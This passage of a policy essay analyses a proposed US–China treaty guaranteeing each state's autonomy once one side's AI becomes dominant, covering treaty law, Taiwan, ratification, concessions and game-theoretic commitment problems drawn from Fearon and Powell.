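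A right to emigrate is gentler, and perhaps the most useful of the four. It gives people some protection against a government that the settlement might otherwise help to entrench, without requiring anyone to invade. But emigration can badly weaken a state. A very wealthy leading state could offer a house and an income to every Chinese engineer, then treat a refused exit permit as a breach that entitled its forces to escort them out. Allowing emigration should therefore be a separate duty. If a government stopped people from leaving, the other side could withhold shared income but not use force.

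Someone must also decide whether an exception applies. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China make their computing power visible to each other, and each can destroy the other's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices. Anyone drafting a guarantee must plan for a leading state that makes bad ones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes before the two sides start destroying things. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other over a new training method. One of the scenario's writers replies that a loose arrangement is still much better than none, and invites the critic to propose a better one. The critic doubts that one exists, because a procedure acceptable to Washington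 would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

An autonomy guarantee makes it easier to handle a deadlock on a panel with members from both sides. If they cannot agree whether an exception applies, the leading state can stay out by default, so neither side has to concede a casting vote. However, a real massacre might continue while the panel argued.

### Third countries and Taiwan

The guarantee should protect other governments as well as those of the United States and China. If the two countries promised only to leave each other alone, they would appear to be dividing the world between them, and most governments have no nuclear weapons to fall back on. MIRI frames its draft treaty as a bilateral agreement because the two countries lead AI by a wide margin. That is a good reason to start with two parties, but not to limit protection to them. Forethought would give countries outside a dominant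 AI project large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so that they are less tempted to steal from it or attack it, although it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project.

Treaty law makes it fairly easy to give rights to governments that are not parties to the guarantee. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two states can create rights for a third, whose assent is presumed unless it indicates otherwise. Under Article 37, the two cannot take those rights away without the third state's consent if they intended the rights to be irrevocable, so the guarantee should say that they are irrevocable. Article 35, however, requires a third state to accept any duties in writing.

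Alliances complicate the guarantee because the leading state will want to keep its right to defend its friends. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping another nation to defend itself, and a dominant state could justify violating a rival's autonomy in the same way. The settlement could allow the leading state to defend an ally only against an attack that has already begun, but the leading state would argue that, with very fast weapons, waiting for the attack to begin would mean losing the ally.

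Taiwan is a difficult case for every part of the guarantee. China claims the island, which has its own elected government and armed forces. If the settlement protects China's territory as Beijing defines it, the United States promises not to oppose a Chinese takeover. If it lists Taiwan as a protected state, China will not sign. Existing law does not resolve this. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from force "in their international relations", but Beijing regards Taiwan as a domestic affair. Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to give rights to third states, but Taiwan's statehood is disputed.

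A guarantee that covers Taiwan without saying who owns it is more promising than one that leaves Taiwan out. Leaving it out would let each side sign with its own interpretation, and the disagreement would return in the first crisis. Instead, each party could promise not to use any of the forbidden means to take control of territory that it did not administer on the day of signing, "without prejudice to any claim". This would protect Taiwan's present government without calling it a state. China would give up forcible unification but not its claim, and the United States would have to promise not to use the freeze to turn Taiwan into a base against the mainland.

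A worldwide freeze would also protect land that states had seized by force before signing. The 1970 declaration says that nobody should recognise such gains as legal, so the guarantee would have to repeat this while forbidding the use of AI-derived weapons to reverse them. Some governments that had lost land would refuse to sign.

### How long it lasts, and the legal ways out

The core promise should be permanent, because an expiry date would start the race for position that Moorhouse fears. Income sharing and inspection rules can go in annexes with openly interim terms. Forethought recommends such terms for governing a joint AI project, and the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once adopted them. The parties could review the annexes every ten years, by which time their officials might better understand the AI advice they receive. If a review failed, the old terms would continue,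 so neither side could gain by refusing to agree.

The guarantee should explicitly rule out withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, but it may do so if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies that right. A dominant state that wanted to leave would argue that one of these exceptions applied.

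A newly dominant state would be most tempted to leave the treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. A state may invoke such a change if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. A newly dominant America could argue that it signed as one of two rough equals and that they are no longer equal. But the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and an early deal exists because they foresaw this one. The settlement should say so explicitly, and broadly enough that the winner cannot claim to have expected a stronger army but not a superintelligence. The argument would be weaker against a promise of autonomy alone than against a promise to share benefits. Leaving a neighbour alone requires much the same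 conduct however strong a state becomes, while a fixed share of all future income might grow from billions of dollars to a large part of the solar system.

Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and still expressly agrees that a treaty remains in force can no longer use Article 62 to escape it. The parties could therefore reaffirm the settlement every year, or each time a new generation of AI systems appeared. A refusal would also warn the trailing state early.

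Article 52 creates a different danger, because it voids any treaty that a state obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American AI system can automate nearly all remote work and China threatens war unless development slows. Washington avoids war by accepting an agreement that mostly constrains the United States and might also give China older AI models or direct economic benefits. If an autonomy settlement began this way, American lawyers could later call it void. Article 44 would not let them drop only the clauses they disliked, so the whole treaty would be void, including any promise that protected the United States. Reaffirming the treaty under Article 45 would not help, because that article does not cover coercion. The remedy is to sign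 before there is a crisis, or to negotiate a new treaty after the threat has been withdrawn. If a dominant state instead forced terms on a loser, the loser could invoke Article 52 but would have nobody to enforce it.

A smaller breach by the weaker side could also end the whole guarantee. Under Article 60, a serious violation of a two-party treaty allows the other side to terminate it. If China hid one data centre from inspectors, the United States might claim it was no longer bound by its promise not to overthrow the Chinese government. The same article lets the parties set their own rules for breaches, and they should agree that a state caught cheating on inspections can lose other benefits of the treaty but never its protection. The treaty should also say that the guarantee continues in wartime, because Article 73 leaves open what happens to treaties when fighting starts.

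The settlement itself should state these rules. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) records that the United States signed the convention in April 1970 and the president sent it to the Senate the following year. The Senate has never approved it, although American officials accept many of its rules as customary law.

### A sample clause, and how to evade it

The central clause might read:

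> No party shall use armed force, covert action, interference with computer networks, or concealed or individually targeted persuasion to change another party's borders, government or political system, nor shall it obstruct that party's trade with others for that purpose. Each party is responsible for its agencies, its companies and every AI system they build, including successor systems and any technology those systems design. The parties foresee that one of them may come to dominate the others. No party may cite such dominance as a reason to suspend or leave the agreement.

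Suppose that the United States becomes dominant and its president wants the Chinese government gone.

The president could start by looking for a loophole in the words "armed force". American officials have argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that the strikes on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest also examine a 2014 bill that defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A strike that machines carried out in one afternoon could fall outside both parts of that definition. The president might disable China's missile launchers this way and call it a safety inspection. The drafters could respond by defining force by its effects, so that destroying, disabling or taking control of another party's weapons counts as force, whatever the method.

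He could then say that he had acted to protect an ally, since the clause forbids certain acts only when they are meant "to change" a government or its borders. If the Chinese government collapsed a week later, he would call that unintended. Removing the purpose test would stop this argument, but it would also forbid him to sink a submarine that was attacking Japan, so the clause would again need a self-defence exception.

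The president could also change who counts as the other party, for example by recognising a group of exiles as China's lawful government and accepting their invitation to send troops. The text can prevent this by defining a party's government as the one that controls its territory, until its own citizens replace it without outside help. The president would then need a revolt in China, and would have to hide any part he played in starting it.

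Finally, an AI service could undermine a rival government without covert influence. Suppose an American company offers a free, openly labelled AI tutor in Chinese that answers questions about history and politics honestly and tailors each answer to the user who asked for it. If three hundred million people use the tutor, the Communist Party may lose control of public opinion, and the company could speed this up by slightly changing which facts the tutor mentions first. If the guarantee banned the tutor, Washington would have to silence an American company for telling the truth. It would be simpler to let Beijing block the tutor and to forbid the United States from getting around the block, for example by beaming the service in from satellites. That would protect China's political system, but it would also commit the United States to respecting Chinese censorship.

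## What leaders on each side would have to give up

An American president who signed a clause guaranteeing China's autonomy would have to tell voters that the United States will respect Chinese censorship, which is one of the smaller concessions. Xi Jinping would have to make concessions that are just as hard for his party to accept. In a deal made before one side's AI dominates, each leader has to accept the terms that would apply if their side lost as well as those that would apply if it won.

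### What the United States would concede

The biggest thing leaders would give up is the option of total victory. Many American politicians would like to see the Chinese Communist Party fall, and the settlement would stop a president from bringing that about even if a dominant AI system one day made it easy.

American leaders would give up little at present by renouncing regime change, because the administration already disclaims it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December 2026 that Washington was attempting neither regime change nor the "strangulation of China", but that it does insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Colby was describing one administration's policy, whereas a guarantee would also bind later administrations, including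 one that found the balance overwhelmingly favourable.

Support for Chinese dissidents is harder to settle. The sample clause forbids only concealed or individually targeted persuasion, so Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, could go on publishing news in Mandarin. Secret payments to an opposition group would have to stop. Open grants to exile organisations fall between these cases, and Congress would want to keep them while Beijing would call them subversion.

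Washington would also have to reveal some of what American companies are building, since a promise about how a system will behave means little to a rival that does not know the system exists. But the facts that would reassure Beijing, such as how capable the system is and where it runs, would also help Chinese engineers copy it or Chinese agents sabotage it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested something much more modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which they could do without sharing any results.

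Whether the United States must give up export controls depends on how the guarantee treats economic pressure. If it bars a state only from blocking other sellers, Washington could still restrict exports of its own chips, but it would have to stop pressing the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chip-making machines and stop applying its rules to foreign factories that use American technology. That would end much of the present policy, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. The sample clause is more lenient, since it forbids obstructing trade only when the aim is to change a rival's borders or government, and American officials would say their aim is to stay ahead.

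If the chip controls were relaxed as a concession, China could see at once whether the chips had arrived. But relaxing them would also narrow the American lead, which makes racing more tempting in Roussel and colleagues' model. It would therefore be safer to relax them after the settlement is in force than in advance.

The president would also have to defend the deal at home, as Gerald Ford did after he and 34 other leaders, including the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. The signatories declared Europe's borders inviolable and promised not to intervene in each other's internal affairs. The text was not legally binding and did not recognise Soviet control of Eastern Europe, but critics still accused Ford of abandoning the region, and Ronald Reagan attacked him over it in the 1976 Republican primaries. That autumn, answering a debate question that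 mentioned Helsinki, Ford insisted that there was no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, which hurt him further. An autonomy settlement would openly concede much more than Helsinki did.

Allies would worry about what else the president had promised. Taiwan has particular reason to worry, because loose remarks at a summit can become commitments. According to the Chinese account of the leaders' November 2026 meeting, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Mint's opinion article *The geopolitics of a post-APEC world* (2026) argues that Beijing uses such thin texts to create norms. It compares the summit to the 1943 Cairo conference, which put China's claim to Taiwan in writing.

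### How firmly a president can bind the United States

American law offers several ways to make an international promise, which differ in who must agree at the start and how easily a later government can get out.

| Form | Who must agree | How a later government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The president withdraws, or Congress passes a conflicting law |
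| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Congress repeals its approval; lawyers dispute whether a president can leave alone |
| Executive agreement | The president | The next president ends it |
| Political commitment | The president | Any president drops it, without breaking any law |

Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty would need votes from both. A crackdown in Xinjiang or a collision near Taiwan could also stall it. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in June 1979, then asked the Senate to put it aside in January 1980, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan. Lawmakers who want nobody to build a dominant system may oppose an autonomy treaty too. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress in November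 to ban superintelligence. Senators who agree with her would have to approve a treaty that assumes somebody will build a dominant system.

An American president needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty but, in practice, can leave one without it. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Both treaties allowed withdrawal. If the guarantee prohibited it, a president who withdrew anyway would break international law, but an American court would probably decline to stop him.

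Congress has tried to limit presidents' power to leave treaties. A December 2023 law forbids them to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but nobody has tested it yet. An earlier law required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration left in 2020 without giving that notice, and the Justice Department's lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional.

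Congress can also override a treaty. Since the 1880s the Supreme Court has held that when a treaty and a federal statute conflict, American courts apply whichever came later. If a future Congress ordered the intelligence services to finance an uprising in China, the United States would be breaching its obligations to Beijing, but the order would be valid under American law. American courts will not enforce many treaties against officials until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In 2008 the Supreme Court let Texas execute José Medellín, a Mexican prisoner, despite an International Court of Justice ruling that the federal government accepted as binding on the country.

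The firmest package would therefore combine a treaty, a statute making it a crime for officials or developers to violate the treaty, and a condition in the Senate's consent barring the president from withdrawing unilaterally. A determined president with a friendly Congress could still repeal the statute and defy the rest. But the package would make betrayal slower and more public, and more people would have to agree to it.

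Trump's assurances to Xi have no such backing. In Shenzhen in November, he told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### What China would concede

China's leaders would give up the hope of dominating others. In 2017 their government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If China came out ahead, the settlement would forbid it to use its lead to take Taiwan, subvert Japan or interfere covertly in American elections. American voters would then have to trust the Chinese government to keep its word.

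If China trailed, the party would have to accept second place in the most powerful technology, which would be painful because it claims to have ended a century of foreign humiliation. Offers of American technology may not make up for it. China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that Washington lets it buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own supply. He has an interest in showing that export controls do little harm to American sales, but if he is right, Beijing would rather have weaker chips of its own than depend on a rival.

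Inspection would be a further sacrifice, because a weaker power often relies on secrecy for protection. After Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in November to a dialogue on nuclear risks, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) called three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. The same logic applies to data centres, where inspectors would show Washington either that China was too far behind to be much of a threat or that it was close enough to give Washington a reason to hurry.

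The United States might also ask for limits on repression, or for a right to leave. At Helsinki, Brezhnev accepted passages on human rights and contact between people in return for the language on borders. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report Soviet violations. The authorities imprisoned many of its members, and it closed in 1982, but the accords had given the dissidents a text to cite. Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely and will probably see any similar passage as a tool for bringing them down. A right to emigrate would be a smaller concession, since it would not restrict the party's methods at home.

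China could easily ratify a guarantee, because the party leadership controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislative body that approves important treaties. It could reverse the guarantee just as easily. In 2018 the full congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms. The United States can break its word too, but China has no opposition senators or independent newspapers to warn the other side that its leaders are considering doing so.

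### Why a promise to the state may not reassure its ruler

A guarantee to the Chinese state protects it from foreigners, but autocrats who lose power by force mostly lose it to their own officers and colleagues. The settlement might even encourage a coup. A general might reason that the leading state would share more with a friendlier government, and that his new government would immediately inherit the guarantee if he overthrew Xi without foreign help.

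The leading state could reduce that temptation by promising to give no extra benefits, at least for some years, to a government that came to power through a coup. The promise would concern its own money and would not oblige it to defend anyone. But it would also penalise a reformer who seized power in order to hold elections.

Rulers also find it hard to tell a home-grown revolt from a foreign plot. At a regional summit in 2022, Xi urged fellow leaders to guard against outside forces instigating "colour revolutions", popular uprisings against post-Soviet and other governments. If AI can run untraceable influence campaigns, a ruler facing mass protests may conclude that the leading state has broken its promise even when it has done nothing. He will also remember that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 and that rebels backed by Western aircraft overthrew him in 2011. To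 reassure such a ruler fully, the leading state would have to protect him from his own people, which a democracy should refuse to do.

### Whether a guarantee would make autocracy permanent

Autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party imprisoned him and sent the army in anyway. Two years later, a coup in Moscow collapsed because enough soldiers hesitated. A police force of AI systems would have no one like Xu to refuse orders, and if it also watched every citizen, it could stop an opposition from forming.

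The guarantee matters more in such a country than in an ordinary autocracy, because the better AI policing works, the more of the remaining chance that the regime falls comes from foreign pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autocracy has a 2% chance each year of falling to its own people and a 1% chance of falling to foreign pressure. Its chance of lasting a century is about 5%, and a guarantee that removed the foreign pressure would raise this to about 13%. If AI policing cuts the domestic risk to 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century is about 33% without the guarantee and 90% with it.

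This is a serious argument, and people who accept it may think that a dominant democracy has a duty to free more than a billion people. Its weak point is the 1%. The stronger forms of foreign pressure on a nuclear-armed country risk a war that could kill hundreds of millions. Even a bloodless removal would leave one government deciding which others may exist. If that government later became an autocracy, with the same police, no outside power could resist it. A settlement would protect the rulers of autocracies now, and it would also protect the citizens of democracies if that happened.

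Nuclear deterrence already protects the Chinese government from invasion, as it protected the Soviet government, which fell from within. So protection from foreign armies alone does not make a regime permanent. Domestic policing does, and a government can acquire that with or without a treaty. Guaranteeing a regime's autonomy therefore does harm only if the leading state would otherwise have used its dominance to replace the regime with something better.

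Moorhouse's case for keeping several independent systems also supports a settlement, but citizens who cannot leave or read foreign news gain little from that variety. The case for pluralism therefore depends heavily on the right to emigrate. If China refused to allow emigration, avoiding war would be almost the only reason left for the settlement, though that may still be enough.

The leading state should not help rival governments police their people. Benefit sharing could include medicines, energy technology and income, but not systems that identify dissidents or replace soldiers. This limit would be difficult to enforce because the same general-purpose AI model can help develop medicines and identify dissidents.

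### Where the two governments stand

The United States and China have not agreed on an autonomy guarantee, and neither appears to have proposed one in public. But they held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

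Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump and Xi endorsed a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's version, in which the dialogue is for exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement keeps the ordinary term. An incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it does not limit what a dominant state may do on purpose.

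As of 3 December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the November round took place, and no result is public. UDN gave the date as the 27th, and three days before that, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's foreign ministry wrote only that AI should stay under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone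 would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides kept to it, a person could still order an attack on the other side's government.

Trump has been clear that he will not share the American lead in AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and back in Washington he repeated that whoever wins the race wins. On 16 November, three days before the two leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through computing power rented abroad. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want joint management of the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. His description is fair, and such an arrangement would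 give a trailing state very little.

Chinese statements come closer to the language of an autonomy settlement. Beijing's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for globally applicable rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A government that is behind has good reason to ask for such rules, and none of these statements commits China to particular conduct if it takes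 the lead.

Even modest military agreements take a long time to negotiate. After the September visit, Beijing disclosed that the two armed forces were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they were still drafting it in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

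## Why the leading state's promise is hard to believe

Trump's assurance to Xi holds only while the two men are in charge. Even if an American president served for life and sincerely meant the promise, Beijing would have reason to doubt it, because Washington would make it while China could still do serious damage and would have to keep it after China had lost that ability. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

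### How a bargain that suits both sides can fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should almost always be some division of the things in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. Sometimes they hide or lie about their strength and willingness to fight, because doing so can bring better terms. At other times they know of a division that suits everyone but cannot trust each other to keep to it. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems raise the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the lack of trust matters more.

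An example with invented figures shows how much trust a bargain needs. Suppose that what the two states will divide is worth 1 this year and 9 in total afterwards. If the trailing state went to war now, it would have an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1. War is therefore worth 4 to it (half of 10, less 1). If war is also worth 4 to the leading state, both should prefer an even split, which gives each of them 5.

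The trailing state can count only on what it holds today, however. Suppose it holds all of this year's resources, worth 1, and the leading state promises it half of the future, worth 4.5. If war is worth 4 to the trailing state, it needs another 3 from the promise. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing after this year, it should choose peace only if it thinks the leading state is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word (3 divided by 4.5). If it holds only half of this year's resources, it needs 3.5 from the promise, and the required likelihood rises to about 78%.

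These thresholds depend heavily on the cost of war.

| Cost of war to the trailing state | Value of war to it | Trust it needs if it holds everything today | Trust it needs if it holds half today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 67% | 78% |
| 2 | 3 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 2 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 11% |

A full nuclear war would probably destroy more than anyone could gain from it, so a government that expected one should accept almost any promise instead. *The Manhattan Trap* explains why a rival might expect a less destructive war. The rival could attack data centres and chip factories with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, betting that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. It would only have to destroy enough to remove the American lead.

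The trailing state also needs less trust if it cares more about governing itself than about its share of the world's wealth. If it valued secure autonomy at 80% of everything to be had, the promise would be worth 7.2 to it, and a state holding half of today's resources would need only about a 49% chance that the leading state kept its promise.

### Why a sincere promise is not enough

In Fearon's model of preventive war, neither government doubts the other's motives. One state's chance of winning a war rises once and then stays at the higher level. In every later year, that state can demand a larger share than before, up to the point where its rival would rather fight. With the figures above, the rival should attack now if it expects the leading state's chance of winning to rise from 50% to more than about 57%. At 57%, the leading state could take about two-thirds of everything in every later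 year. The remaining third would be worth 3 to the rival. Even if the rival also received everything this year, its total would be only 4, no more than it could expect from fighting now.

Even a less greedy leading state would be limited in what it could credibly promise. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a rising state can credibly offer at most all of today's resources plus whatever remains later once it has taken as much as it could win by fighting, because it would break any promise to take less. Suppose a year's resources are worth 1, fighting now is worth 4 to the trailing state, and war always costs each side 1. No credible offer can then prevent the trailing state from attacking if it expects the leader's chance of winning to rise above about 77%. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be almost sure to win, at almost no cost to itself, so it could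 credibly offer its rival only about this year's resources, far less than the rival expects from fighting now.

Powell emphasises that a shift in power must be rapid as well as large to prevent a bargain. If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 60%, the leader could credibly offer its rival up to 5.5, which would make a bargain possible. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it could bring decades of change between one negotiation and the next.

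In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger more than it fears a future attack. He gives the example of 1914, when German and Austrian leaders expected Russia to grow much stronger and use its strength in the Balkans, where it could endanger the Austro-Hungarian empire. Russia might have liked to promise not to push that far, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that there was no point in proposing it. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its broader aims. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

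Repeated dealings often make promises reliable, because someone who cheats loses future business. Fearon explains why this may fail when one side can eliminate the other. He imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter this by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim would be dead. A government that has lost power to a dominant rival similarly has little means of punishing a broken promise.

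Concessions by the trailing state can make the problem worse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. China would take a similar risk if a settlement required it to stop its AI programme before receiving any protection.

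Fearon's model allows some ways to avoid a preventive attack. If the trailing state could bind itself to fight later rather than yield, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack now. Nuclear weapons give it something like this ability, as long as they still work. The leading state can also benefit from giving away or limiting some sources of its new strength, since that may prevent an attack. European powers once did something similar when they won territory and let their neighbours make compensating gains.

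### How dominance changes the value of a promise

Patell and Guest apply this theory to the United States and identify two reasons why dominance would make it unusually hard to reassure rivals, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to matter today may be trivial to a dominant state. Suppose the United States would lose $1 trillion, about 3% of a $30 trillion economy, if it broke its promise. If AI made the economy grow at 30% a year for ten years, the same penalty would be less than a quarter of 1% of the economy. Good conduct today is also weak evidence of good conduct later. If a president respects Chinese borders while crossing them could start a nuclear war, that shows little about what he would do once that risk was gone.

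The type shift problem is that the leading state's aims may change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may want more as dominance gets closer. No government has ever held such power, so its rivals have no past behavior to judge by and may assume the worst.

Fear could change a leader's aims as easily as ambition could. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country into war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require starting a war at the best available moment. A dominant state that had promised to leave its rivals alone might reason the same way, since it would have to guard forever against a rival catching up.

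Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival should accept. Attacking brings the losses of war for certain, while holding back brings a large loss only if the leading state betrays it. The rival should therefore hold back only if the chance of betrayal is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from betrayal. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from betrayal, it can accept a 10% chance. In the earlier example, the trailing state has 5 from half of today's resources and half of the future, and it would lose 1 from war and 4.5 from betrayal. It can accept about a 22% chance of betrayal, or equivalently, it needs about 78% trust.

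The longer a promise has to last, the riskier it is to rely on. If there is a 3% chance each year that the leading state's government turns aggressive, the chance that this happens at some point is about 9% over three years and 26% over ten. A rival that expects to catch up soon therefore needs less reassurance.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A promise alone reveals little, because a government that planned to violate its rivals' autonomy would also promise to respect it. Fearon proves a version of this for threats. If a state could get better terms by announcing that it was ready to fight, every state would announce it, and the other side would learn nothing. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it would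 fight.

Governments therefore try to back their words with costly actions. A state that mobilises its army in a crisis spends money and risks war, and a state unwilling to fight might not think that worthwhile. Patell and Guest use a game to ask whether costly signals could also show a leading state's restraint. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leading state becomes dominant and decides whether to trample its rival.

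Suppose war would make each side 10 points worse off, and dominating the rival is worth 100 points to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. An aggressive state then has a strong reason to send whatever signal keeps the peace until it becomes dominant.

*Tying hands* means arranging a penalty that the leading state suffers only if it breaks its word. Public promises are the usual example, since voters and foreign governments may punish a leader who goes back on one. An aggressive state will make the promise too, because refusing would bring war, so the rival can't tell from the promise whether the state is aggressive. But if the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive state will keep its promise, because trampling the rival would gain it nothing.

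A leading state that broke its promise would probably lose far less than 100 through damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if they thought they had gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish cheating in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need to deal with them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei which suggests that concern for reputation can make assurances credible, but the experiment is set in East Asia, where no state today can safely ignore all the others.

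Patell and Guest add that a shift in the government's type could undo a promise of this kind. In their own game, a large enough penalty would prevent this, because it would deter an aggressive government just as it deterred its predecessor. The greater danger is a government that wants dominance more than anyone expected. If it values dominance at 200, a penalty of 100 will not deter it.

A very large penalty could expose one kind of aggressive state. Suppose that it expects to lose 20 by leaving its rivals free to catch up, twice what it would lose by fighting now. It would then refuse any terms with a penalty of more than 110 and fight instead, while a restrained state would accept them. In practice, a refusal would not prove that a state is aggressive, because a restrained state might also refuse for fear that a rival would fake the evidence that triggers the penalty.

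*Sunk costs* are costs that the state pays immediately, whatever it does later. They are a poor way to show restraint, because an aggressive state has more to gain from peace than a restrained one. The restrained state gains only by avoiding a war that would cost it 10, so it will pay at most 10 for the signal. The aggressive state avoids the same war and also wins dominance, so it will pay up to 110. It would therefore accept any price that the restrained state would. Patell and Guest see one small benefit, since voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government has already spent heavily on it.

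*Installment costs* are also paid whatever the state does, but they fall due later. When a state builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and the yearly upkeep is an installment cost. To show restraint, a leading state might agree to fund an international inspection agency. The calculation is the same as for sunk costs, so an aggressive state would pay its dues until it was ready to act, and the payments would become easier to afford as its economy grew.

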